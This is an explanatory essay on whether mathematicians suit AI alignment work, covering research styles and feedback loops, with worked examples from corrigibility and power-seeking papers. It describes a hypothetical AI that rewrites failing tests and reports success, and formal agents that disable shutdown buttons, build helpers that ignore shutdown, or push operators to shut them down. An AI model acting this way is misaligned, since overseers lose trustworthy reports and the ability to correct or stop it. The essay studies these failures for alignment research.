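# Are mathematicians the right people to work on AI alignment, and what other skills does it need?

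## What is alignment research, and where does mathematics enter it?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. For more than a decade, some people in the field have wanted the world's best mathematicians to join them, while others think that a mathematician's training is poorly suited to the problem. The two groups often misunderstand each other because "alignment research" covers several different activities and "mathematician" several different kinds of people.

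Suppose a company gives an AI system a faulty program and tells it to work on the program until it passes a set of automatic tests. The system, which also has permission to edit the test file, replaces the failing tests with tests that cannot fail and reports success. This is a small failure of alignment, because the company wanted software that works. An engineer who opens the test file will spot the change in a minute, so the damage is slight. But if the system programs far better than anyone at the company, and the shortcut lies somewhere in forty thousand lines of code that no employee can follow, nobody can tell whether the company got what it wanted. The most extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability. Students of Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* study why such a system might depart from its operator's intent, and whether the operator could simply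 modify it or switch it off.

### Three kinds of work

Empirical alignment research, which forum writers often call "prosaic", trains, tests or inspects existing models. In the example of the cheating programmer, an empirical team might give a current model several hundred programs to repair, with tests it can edit, and count how often it tampers with the tests. The team would then retrain the model with a penalty for tampering and count again on tasks where it would have to tamper in a new way. This is ordinary experimental science, and the team would have some sort of answer within days or weeks.

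Mathematical theory is the study of what must hold for every system of a certain kind, whether or not anyone has built one. One question is under what conditions a program that can write its own successor can prove that the successor will keep the same goals. Much of this theory is called agent foundations, the study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent, usually in mathematical form. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he spends his days in the field reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and that he has never felt he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous, and he thinks today's models do not show the relevant behaviour. He does not object to others experimenting on today's models, since they are asking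 different questions, such as how to interpret a model or in what ways it is dangerous.

In conceptual work, researchers try to define the problem. Everyone agrees that the cheating programmer went wrong, but it is harder to say what the company "intended" for a test file that nobody there had thought about. Similarly, a researcher who wants an AI to accept correction might look for a definition of "accepts correction" that rules out a system that never resists being switched off only because it has persuaded its operators never to try. The result is a definition or a distinction, often in plain prose, and sometimes just the discovery that two people were using the same word for different things.

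These activities overlap, and agent foundations involves both conceptual and mathematical work. Altair's full title calls the field "not really math, not really science", and his reason is that he uses mathematical methods to study a real phenomenon without yet knowing which mathematical objects are the right ones to study.

The clearest account of where mathematics enters comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that for years recruited mathematicians to work on agent foundations. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) uses the study of cause and effect as its model. For centuries philosophers argued over whether people could learn what causes what without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that data alone sometimes suffice, using probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams whose arrows represent direct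 influence and carry probabilities. Engineers then turned the mathematics into software that infers causes from a table of observations in seconds. MIRI placed the parts of "Friendly AI", its term at the time for AI that is powerful and reliably good for people, at different stages of the same progression from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

Formalisation, the step from philosophy to mathematics, replaces an informal idea with a precise mathematical definition. MIRI thought people were much worse at this step than at the later one, because they tend to leave something out without noticing. Its example was Solomonoff induction, a recipe for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had said that this solved the problem of learning from experience. MIRI held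 that it did not quite do so, for fairly subtle reasons, and worried that a similar mistake could be fatal in the design of a self-improving AI. A mathematician might therefore do two jobs here, finding the definitions and proving things once they are in place. We can know that someone is superb at proof without knowing how good they would be at finding definitions.

### A field without agreed problems

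Many researchers call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that people in the field do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success. The term comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean, roughly, the shared ideas and techniques that scientists use to solve puzzles. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an entry by Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, applies the label to alignment in general but adds that there is broad agreement on a cluster of phenomena that need a paradigm. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* is more pessimistic. It says that there is no universally accepted description of the alignment problem, and that some people doubt the field will ever settle on one paradigm. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that researchers disagree even about the main threats. Some expect an AI to seize control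 outright, while others expect humans to lose control gradually, and one group's research plans can look scarcely useful to another.

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, is a good contrast to alignment research. A new paper in complexity theory usually offers a familiar type of result, such as a faster algorithm or a proof that no fast algorithm exists. Referees know how valuable each type is and how to check it. Students can get a list of open problems, and if someone solves one, even rival researchers have to accept the result.

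Alignment researchers mostly lack the tight feedback loops that complexity theorists have. A feedback loop is the process by which a researcher learns whether a result is right, and it is tight when the answer comes quickly and clearly. Mathematics has a tight loop because experts generally end up agreeing about a proof, even if a long one takes months to check. The test-tampering experiment also has a fairly tight loop, at least for the model under test, but it doesn't establish whether the cure would hold in a far more capable model. Researchers who propose a definition of "agent" may not learn for years whether it is right.

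This makes it hard to judge a researcher. An employer can't count solved problems if nobody agrees which problems matter, and a senior colleague's opinion may mostly reflect which research plan the colleague favours. The forum question *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* (2025) discusses a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues against relying on a famous record from another field instead. He says people who earned their reputations in fields with tight feedback loops might not do equally great work away from them. He may be wrong about how many would fail, but a prize for proofs is weak evidence of how well someone will do work that nobody can check in the same way.

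People disagree about how much feedback alignment theorists could get if they wanted it. In a long comment under Altair's post, a reader from outside the field objected to his lack of interest in experiments. The reader argued that experiments show whether a mathematical framework describes anything real, and that two kinds of test subject are already available: humans, who are somewhat agent-like, and current AI models, which are easy to query. The reader saw no reason to trust a theory of agents about future AI if it couldn't be applied to either. Altair had compared his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing founded in 1936 without running experiments. The reader replied that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that can be formalised neatly, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Another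 commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that first-principles thinking had produced relativity and information theory as well as Turing's machines. Neither side could point to a result in agent foundations that settles the dispute. A proof quickly shows a theorist whether a conclusion follows from the definitions, but the critic wanted feedback on the definitions themselves.

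### How the question arose

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) explained that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, aimed its recruiting at mathematics and computer science because much of the work required researchers "to invent new math". The plans included a summer programme for mathematically exceptional high-school students, costing roughly $30,000, and a document of open problems attractive enough to interest people who did not care about AI risk. The following January, Louie Helm (2013) wrote in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* that he had first taken Friendly AI for a programming problem but had found that "it's actually mostly a math problem". According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, notes of a discussion with the institute, a MIRI participant said he had shifted his focus from strategy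 to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because he thought no one else would make the technical progress.

Most of the later debate already appears in the comments on Helm's post. A colleague qualified the slogan there, conceding that most of the open problems were still "at the stage of philosophy". He explained that MIRI wanted great mathematicians anyway because it expected to turn those problems into mathematical ones and then solve them, perhaps inventing new mathematics on the way. A reader objected that it was premature to call the new mathematics "fundamental" when everyone was still so confused, and the colleague withdrew the word. The same reader still thought it sensible to put mathematicians on the problem, since only a mathematical theory would be accurate enough and other people probably could not develop one.

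From about 2021, forum users in this debate began using Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, as shorthand for the best mathematicians alive. Some meant Tao himself, some meant anybody of his calibre, and some meant Tao and teenagers who might grow up to match him. In June 2022 a forum user who signs as P. posted a draft email asking Tao to consider alignment, and invited other readers to object or to suggest people of similar talent. One commenter under *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to assist mathematical reasoning* complained of hearing the idea several times a year with no reason given except that "he's famous for being very smart".

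### Which mathematicians, and what about them?

In these arguments, "mathematician" can mean at least four kinds of researcher, who may all be brilliant at mathematics but are used to very different feedback. Pure mathematicians prove theorems about numbers, shapes and other abstract structures, mostly for their own sake. Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what programs can and cannot do. Physicists build simplified models of real systems and expect to correct them using measurements. Machine-learning researchers with strong mathematics analyse how neural networks learn and can test their analysis by training one.

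The difference matters in practice. One person who answered P. suggested the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson because his area seemed more relevant to alignment than Tao's fields. Helm's reading list has a similar emphasis. Of its 22 university courses, ten are in mathematics and eight in computer science, and half of the mathematics courses are in logic and related fields such as set theory and model theory. The list has no courses in geometry or number theory, fields in which many pure mathematicians became famous. It also has none in game theory, which one commenter thought was a serious omission because an AI must deal with other agents. The list reflects MIRI's work in 2013, and somebody planning experiments on today's models would write a different one.

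In all four groups, mathematical ability is distinct from a career in mathematics. The ability is a talent for abstract reasoning that a person may have at seventeen. Twenty years in the profession add deep knowledge of some area, a reputation, and settled habits about what counts as a good problem. An argument for recruiting people with the ability need not be an argument for recruiting people with the career, or vice versa. Muehlhauser wanted the ability and regarded the career as something of an obstacle. He wanted young people because they were more open to radical ideas, were "not yet entrenched in careers and status games", and were, he believed, better at inventing new mathematics.

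Readers asked Muehlhauser whether he would turn away Edward Witten, then sixty, and he said that of course he would not. (Witten is a physicist with a Fields Medal in mathematics, so the categories overlap.) On age, one commenter cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the maximum, while the average quality of each contribution stays level. The commenter then recalled having previously cited studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive, and did not resolve the conflict.

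*What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* makes a similar distinction, despite its title. The poster considers Tao too old and has two younger prodigies in mind. The poster accepts that Yudkowsky is probably right that paying such a person would not by itself produce useful work on the hard version of alignment, and asks whether the missing abilities could be taught. That question makes sense only if the person lacks training or experience rather than talent.

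## Why might excellent mathematicians do badly at alignment?

Some people expect great mathematicians to disappoint in alignment because they think a career in mathematics builds habits that do harm in other fields. Others think a mathematical reputation is weak evidence of the abilities alignment needs. Neither group usually doubts the mathematicians' intelligence. Answering one of these worries may not answer the other, and several of the arguments apply to anyone who has succeeded in any field.

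### Changing the problem to suit the tools

Mathematicians often solve a problem by turning it into one they already know how to handle. In the 1730s the people of Königsberg wondered whether anyone could walk through the town and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler ignored the streets and distances and considered only which pieces of land each bridge joined. A walker who reaches a piece of land by one bridge needs another to leave by, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four pieces of land had an odd number, so no such walk exists. Solving the simplified problem answered the townspeople's question because they had asked only whether a route existed. If they had wanted the shortest walk over all the bridges, Euler would have needed the distances he ignored.

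According to the toolkit argument, mathematicians are very good at recasting a problem but much less practised at checking whether the new problem still captures the original question. In pure mathematics this check often matters little, because a number theorist who fails at one problem and solves a neighbouring one still has a publishable theorem. In alignment, solving the neighbouring problem may be useless. For example, a researcher who wants an AI that accepts correction, and who knows a lot of game theory, might recast the problem as a game between operator and machine in which the operator's preferences are a fixed list of numbers. Many theorems cover such games. But nobody knows how to write down the operator's preferences, which was a large part of the original difficulty, and the recast problem treats them as already known.

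A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread about academics who fear that AI will take their jobs, explains the pressure behind this habit with an example from computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve at all. Programs are so varied that most questions about them are intractable, so researchers make progress by moving to the parts of the field that have enough structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, so it has the same difficulty. Other problems in agent foundations are ill-defined. For example, counterlogicals are supposed to capture what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such objects exist, so somebody has to work out by philosophical argument which properties a substitute should have before a mathematician can look for one. The commenter thinks progress is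 possible if people can make the problems tractable without losing "all their relevance to AI". A working mathematician replied that they felt the same way.

The toolkit argument predicts that when tractability and relevance conflict, a mathematician will give up relevance. This is a guess about psychology, but a reasonable one, since mathematicians build careers on tractable problems. The habit isn't unique to them, though. In a Hacker News discussion of *Every mathematician has only a few tricks*, a 2020 MathOverflow question, one commenter thought the same was true of engineers, and remembered a colleague who would pause over an annoying problem and then "redefine it to have a very easy solution". But if an engineer redefines the wrong thing, a customer will usually complain. Pure mathematicians have no customers to correct them, and to that extent the argument applies to them in particular.

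### Formalising too soon

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in theoretical computer science, described two traps for people with his background. He worked on what the field calls deconfusion, which means making a loosely used concept clear enough to reason with. This work can be miserable. An argument that seemed right fails when a colleague finds a flaw, or when two readers turn out to mean different things by the same term. One trap is that the researcher then remembers a subject where a proof stays proved, and concludes that they should have been formal from the start.

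Shimi calls the resulting trap obsessive formalisation. The researcher writes down a quick, ad hoc definition and studies its properties, which is real mathematics and feels like real work. Relieved to be working formally again, they can easily neglect to check whether the definition fits the idea. Shimi used himself as an example. He had published a definition of goal-directedness, roughly the extent to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that he had made this mistake. Shimi had also written most of a post arguing that he didn't need to look at what people wanted the concept for. He later decided that this was wrong, because the intended uses supply the constraints a good definition must meet. This is only one person's account, but it describes his own mistake in a particular piece of work, and most of this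 debate rests on weaker evidence.

His remedies all delay committing to a definition. He suggests assuming that a new definition is wrong and looking for where it fails, and he had recently looked for cases in which his own definition could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. He also suggests building several toy models that contradict each other, to make it obvious that nobody can just pick one. Wentworth formalises a concept for one use at a time, then tries to unify the results. He generally expects to need at least three uses, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, told Shimi that his work involved the kind of abstraction found in category theory, a highly formal branch of mathematics, except that he kept his ideas vague until they settled into a final shape. Garrabrant has a doctorate in mathematics, so mathematical training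 evidently doesn't rule out this sort of patience.

In a forum discussion of agent foundations, one participant pointed out that people can doodle in mathematics. Physicists and economists often do this, using equations to sketch a problem about as roughly as other people would in words. If that's right, early formalisation does no harm as long as the researcher remembers that it is a sketch. Shimi could accept this, since his objection is to falling in love with the result. Another participant agreed that doodling was possible, but said that people who stumble on a mathematical model easily fall into confirmation bias and stop asking whether it makes sense. He or she worried that this was happening in agent foundations.

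Even people who stay objective about their definition can fall into Shimi's other trap, which is to judge it as they would judge finished mathematics. Modern mathematicians work with fascinating and complicated objects, so a definition that needs none of them can look unimpressive. Yet Shimi found that most deconfusion needs only basic objects, such as graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. He allowed for one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning in worlds too complex for the learner to describe in full, which uses measure theory and functional analysis. More advanced mathematics may also become useful later, when someone wants to work out what follows from a definition. Shimi also thought that generality did little harm in published work but gave newcomers the false idea that they needed far more than undergraduate mathematics.

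He was firmest about elegance, which he would always give up for accuracy. Terence Tao told a story that shows why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Johannes Kepler knew of six planets, with five gaps between them, and there are exactly five Platonic solids, the perfectly regular ones such as the cube. Kepler fitted the solids between the spheres of the planets and thought the theory was beautiful. To confirm it, he needed Tycho Brahe's observations, the only really good ones at the time. They did not fit the theory, and Kepler eventually concluded that the orbits were ellipses. Someone with an elegant definition of "agent" has no comparable observations to check it against.

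However, some mathematical standards may suit alignment well. *Optimization Amplifies* gives the example of 82,000, whose digits are all 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. A mathematician would call it an open problem whether any larger number also has this property in base 6, while a scientist might say that there clearly isn't one. The mathematician's caution could be useful if a powerful AI is searching for the rare exception that everyone else has dismissed.

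Shimi's argument is the most specific to mathematical training of any in this debate. He gives philosophers and most social scientists the opposite advice, to build more mathematical models, because their suspicion of formalism already protects them from some of the dangers.

### Reputations made where answers come quickly

Yudkowsky's argument about feedback loops is item 40 of his 2022 post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He doubts that celebrated people would do equally great work without quick feedback, and notes that they chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. He also thinks that whatever alignment requires is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* quotes his prediction that such recruits will not know where the real difficulties are and "cannot tell the difference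 between good and bad work". He concedes that strong talents have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, are interested, and have done the reading.

A mathematics student who relies on a false lemma finds out when a supervisor reads the proof, and after a few thousand such corrections has a good sense of which steps are safe. That sense might carry over to subjects without such corrections, or the person might be just as confident there and wrong much more often.

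Mathematicians could fairly object that their feedback is less tight than outsiders imagine. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, a forum post, claimed that others can build on a person's mathematics without misunderstanding the definitions or needing intuitions that are hard to convey. A mathematician commented that anyone who had done research in pure mathematics was very unlikely to hold that view. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, and for most of that time nobody could have told him whether he was on the right track. But after he announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a serious gap within months. Mathematicians can tolerate a long wait to learn whether their approach is right, but they eventually find out whether their proof works, while someone trying to define "agent" may never get a comparable verdict.

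How strongly Yudkowsky's warning in item 40 applies also depends on the job. alkjash's *AI safety for mathematicians* describes AI safety as a network of connected problems rather than a single problem like the Riemann Hypothesis. A theorem about how neural networks learn can be tested by experiment the following week, so a mathematician who proves one still gets fairly tight feedback. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?* concerns a much harder case, in which the easiest route to success probably involves creating a new kind of AI that is easier to align, and the warning applies most strongly there.

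The argument in item 40 applies as well to chess champions and star programmers as it does to mathematicians. In a 2021 forum exchange, one commenter applied the same reasoning to Elon Musk, in response to claims that alignment would be much closer to success if he deliberately worked on it. The commenter argued that many ways of making money come with good feedback, and that chief executives may succeed more through drive than through choosing the right strategy at the outset. Item 40 is a good argument against hiring by fame, but it gives no reason to prefer famous people from any other field with quick feedback over mathematicians.

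### Known domains and new ones

The commenter, who was mainly discussing Tao, thought alignment calls for people who can use what they already know to form mental models that predict what will happen in new domains, whereas mathematical thinking involves exploring a domain that is already known. Nobody has observed an AI far beyond human ability, so anyone predicting how one would behave has to extrapolate from other things. The commenter thought political forecasting in times of change might be a closer test of this skill, and would have been more enthusiastic about Tao if he had forecasting as a hobby.

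An opponent replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous because they came up with new domains of thought. The opponent also disliked forecasting as a test, because forecasters spend much of their time aggregating data and expert opinion, where too much creativity may be a handicap, and because many great mathematicians of the past century had naive political views but were no less inventive in their own work.

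Some mathematicians, such as Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, are famous for inventing new tools rather than applying old ones. Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, on a new and far more general kind of object called a scheme. In his doctoral thesis, Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces, which let mathematicians move hard questions from one kind of number system to another where they are easier. One forum user thought Scholze a better choice than Tao, partly because Scholze had built his career on bringing paradigms to areas of mathematics that lacked them. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* described the job of mathematicians in general as inventing languages for things that people could not previously see.

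These examples show that mathematics doesn't only explore known ground and that not every mathematician has the toolkit habit. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. Grothendieck's new concepts could be tested on old problems that other people had posed and cared about, above all the Weil conjectures of 1949. When his methods led to proofs of those conjectures, even a mathematician who found schemes ugly had to admit that they worked. Alignment has no agreed set of conjectures that would vindicate a new concept in this way. Grothendieck and Scholze are also unusual. Another commenter in the 2026 thread mentioned both while complaining that people don't seem inclined to sit with an unresolved question for years and keep its full size in mind. Recruiting Fields medallists in general will bring in brilliant solvers of existing problems as well as inventors of concepts.

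The "known domain" argument may not apply well to Tao himself. Another participant in the 2021 exchange linked to an article on Tao's blog about how a boat can sail into the wind, or faster than it, as evidence that he builds good models of messy phenomena. Someone replied that this was one of the main skills they looked for in conceptual alignment research, and that Tao was great at it. In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Tao also advises mathematicians to learn other fields, ask questions and think about the "big picture", and denies that they need to be geniuses.

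By the end, the original commenter conceded that mathematical genius, especially the kind that creates new mathematics, might be quite highly correlated with being a great alignment researcher. The commenter still doubted that people could use that potential after a whole career in pure mathematics, and thought age mattered a good deal because older people change their beliefs less readily. This is a more modest claim, and it concerns long specialisation more than mathematics.

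### Problems too interesting to leave

A nerd-snipe is a problem so interesting that it draws a researcher away from the purpose that led them to it. At a meeting of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical and theoretical approaches to alignment, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone's alignment plan was really waiting for the solution to a mathematics problem. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, a 2026 post that came out of the meeting, argues that no one has much of an explanation of how even a machine that produced proofs on demand would lead to safe superintelligence. It therefore asks why the people at ILIAD spend their time on mathematics at all.

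The author answers that they are mostly "scrying", or staring hard at one thing to find out about another. MIRI's researchers studied Löb's theorem, a result about when a formal system can trust its own proofs, to become less confused about agents that are part of the world they reason about. They did not expect to build the theorem into a machine. Modelling is more direct. A modeller makes a simplified picture of a real system, such as a neural network in training, and uses it to predict what the system will do.

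Nobody has a theory of how scrying works, so it's hard to tell a promising object of study from a useless one. The object may also become so absorbing that people forget what they wanted to learn from it. The author believes that this happened to academic learning theory, and lists the topics responsible:

- tabular Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker moves among situations few enough to list in a table
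- Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone
- the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way
- learning from examples that all come independently from one unchanging source

These simple cases were all useful at first, and then grew into specialities with prestigious open problems. An AI acting in the world would face too many situations to list in a table, and its actions would change the data it saw next, so a sharper theorem about the simple case may not help anyone understand it. A learning theorist might reply that the field set out to understand learning and has no obligation to help agent foundations. The post doesn't cover what these researchers would otherwise have discovered, so its claim that the field stalled is an informed insider's opinion.

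The author finds the condition rather charming in one person. It does damage in a whole discipline, because jobs and prestige can keep a topic going long after natural curiosity has run out. This could happen in any academic field. The author guesses that modellers are somewhat less prone to it than scryers, since a model either predicts well or doesn't, and thinks the question is worth investigating. If the guess is right, pure mathematicians are more prone to it than people who test their mathematics on real systems. Agent foundations researchers are prone to it too. The author teases them for proposing a quick detour to learn category theory and then formalise it all in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

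A commenter on the post defends famous problems, arguing that when mathematicians single one out, they are usually betting that nobody can solve it without first developing a theory that clarifies a whole area. The commenter suggests that people trying to build a rocket before modern science might do well to have a third of the group predict how objects move, a third build a very tall tower and the rest make really big explosions, even though nobody needs the tower. Sometimes the bet fails, as when someone settles a conjecture with standard techniques and everyone learns little. On this account, an absorbing problem is a distraction only if someone chose it badly, but nobody has a theory of how to choose well.

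Recruiters have tried to use the same weakness. In 2012, MIRI planned a list of open problems to attract people indifferent to AI risk, in effect to nerd-snipe them. In the 2026 thread, one participant asked whether that strategy had ever persuaded anyone of the underlying arguments or produced obviously useful work.

### Ability without the habits

Another difference raised in the same thread is that work on AI can easily make things worse, for instance by helping to build more powerful systems before anyone can control them. In mathematics you can generally make some progress on a problem, and you can hardly make it worse except by giving other people bad advice. A mathematician who assumes that any contribution is at least harmless would be relying on an instinct that is sound in mathematics but not in AI. This worry does apply to mathematicians in particular, although a warning might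 be enough to deal with it.

The same may be true of other habits. Someone can learn to distrust neat definitions, as Shimi did, without reasoning any worse. The opponent in the 2021 exchange thought critics underestimated how much better a world-class mathematician is than an average researcher, perhaps by a factor of more than a thousand on some measures. If even a little of that advantage carried over to alignment, it could outweigh many bad habits. The original commenter accepted the size of the gap but expected equally large differences in the separate skill that alignment needs, so the best mathematician might still be far from the best at alignment.

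Their disagreement came down to whether anyone can recognise that separate skill. The commenter thought that alignment researchers could judge a newcomer's promise after a trial period, much as English professors could tell whether Tao has a talent for writing. The opponent found it laughable that safety researchers might take Tao on and then decide he wasn't a good fit, when nobody has aligned a general AI and the field disagrees about the right approach. Yudkowsky's argument unexpectedly gives the opponent some support, because if hardly anyone can tell good alignment work from bad, a failed trial and a Fields Medal are both weak evidence of how well a mathematician would do at alignment.

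## How does choosing a definition differ from proving a theorem?

Mathematicians mostly earn their reputations with proofs, but the step that worried MIRI was finding the definitions. Dividing a cake shows how different the two can be. Suppose Ann likes icing and Ben likes fruit. Ann cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, and Ben takes the one he prefers. It is easy to prove that each gets at least half the cake by their own estimate. If Carla joins them, someone has to decide what "fair" means for three people, and a natural definition is that each gets at least a third by their own estimate. But even when a division meets this definition, Ann might think that she got a third, Ben a half and Carla a sixth, and so envy Ben. Any theorem about such divisions would still be true, so rechecking its proof wouldn't reveal the problem with the definition. Nobody would have noticed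 this problem with two people, because someone who thinks they have at least half can't think that the other person has more.

In a forum discussion about how to enter AI safety research, one participant said that studying mathematics helps people learn to formalise. They gave the example of a linear algebra student who senses that a matrix has some property and then has to prove it. Another participant thought this was a different activity, because the student already has definitions of "matrix" and the property, and only has to turn an informal idea into a proof. Someone who formalises has to create definitions that capture a piece of the world. The second participant allowed that practice at one might help with the other, but suspected that it didn't.

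### A button that the agent should leave alone

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully knows, and a guard who is ready to blow it up at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could get round this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being blown up, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

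Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a version of this idea in a small model. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Soares and colleagues first wrote down in words what they wanted:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
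- It does not try to prevent a press.
- It does not try to cause one.
- Any helpers or successors that it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

The programmers have one function, U_N, that scores the ordinary goal, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Running is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it disables the button, it loses 1 for doing so but gets 9 for certain, so it disables the button. The programmers could make shutting down more valuable, but if they make it too valuable, the agent will try to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose to persuade the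 programmers to shut it down.

Their indifference proposal compensates the agent for a press. For each action a that the agent might take first, the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E is the expected value and the vertical bar means "given". After a press, the agent receives U_S plus this amount. In the example f is 10 − 1 = 9, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it. Disabling it is still worth only 9, and the agent leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues proved the general result: the agent will not pay any cost, however small, to change the probability of a press.

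Now suppose the job requires a helper program. Making the helper obey the button takes a little effort, so the agent can gain 0.1 utility by building one that ignores it. U_S assigns a very low value, say −100, to a helper that keeps running after a button press.

| The agent's choice | Value if nobody presses | Value after a press | Compensation after a press | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
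| Leave the button alone, build an obedient helper | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | cannot happen | none | 9 |
| Leave the button alone, build a helper that ignores it | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The agent builds the disobedient helper to save 0.1, because the compensation rises by enough to cover the disaster. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm. Their proof is one line long because the conclusion follows directly from the indifference theorem, so the property they had asked for also makes the system unsafe.

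Soares and colleagues found another failure, which involves a coin. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching should be worth 5. But under the formula, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. It would therefore arrange to be shut down after tails, as though this prevented tails. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but they were less hopeful about the helper problem, which comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids the helper problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

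The indifference theorem rules out one kind of manipulation, in which the agent sacrifices some of its ordinary goal to make a button press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues noted that this is not a definition of manipulation. An agent that takes extra care over an obedient helper may reassure the programmers, and so make a press less likely, without manipulating anyone. The agent with the coin manipulates the button but, by its own reckoning, sacrifices nothing. The proofs were very useful for testing a definition because they showed consequences that anyone could compare with the list of wishes. But someone first had to write the list, then think of the helper and see that it mattered.

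The list also has problems that no formula can solve by itself. One is how much effort an agent should spend on keeping its helpers obedient if it should "otherwise" pursue its ordinary goal. If there is no limit, it may waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Another is what shutting down means for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. It could halt all the heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby, or it could spend days taking the building apart.

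*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down. If the AI escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button. The proposal deliberately gives up the wish that an agent should not cause its button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, while Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious. A proof can't settle that disagreement, because it is about which properties we should want an agent to have.

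A commenter under *Agent foundations* gave a simpler example of how hard the concept is to define. An empty Python terminal, a window where the user types commands in a programming language, is in a sense already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever the user tells it. The commenter felt that this left something out, but found it hard to say where a neat feature of a programming language ends and a corrigible AI begins.

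### Defining power

Many people who worry about AI have argued that systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to make this claim precise, so they had to define "power".

They worked with worlds that have a finite number of states, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the largest possible discounted total reward, which they write as V*.

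Turner and colleagues took from philosophy the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. V* measures how well an agent can do at one goal from a given state, so averaging V* over many reward functions looked like a good measure of power. But this average had two defects. It counted the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer do anything about, and it usually grew without limit as γ approached 1. They therefore subtracted the current reward and rescaled the result:

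POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent collects the same reward R forever, so V* is R/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the average of R, which is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. The state with more options has more power, as one would hope. Turner and colleagues also gave cases where their measure agrees with intuition and an older measure based on information theory does not.

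Using this definition, they proved that in many such worlds most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Imagine a robot that can shut down now, or keep running and later settle permanently in any of nine other states. If it cares almost entirely about the long run, and each of the ten final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, then shutting down is best in only one case out of ten. The general theorem allows any starting beliefs about the rewards, including ones that make some states likelier than others to have the highest reward. If one swaps the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting cases favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer.

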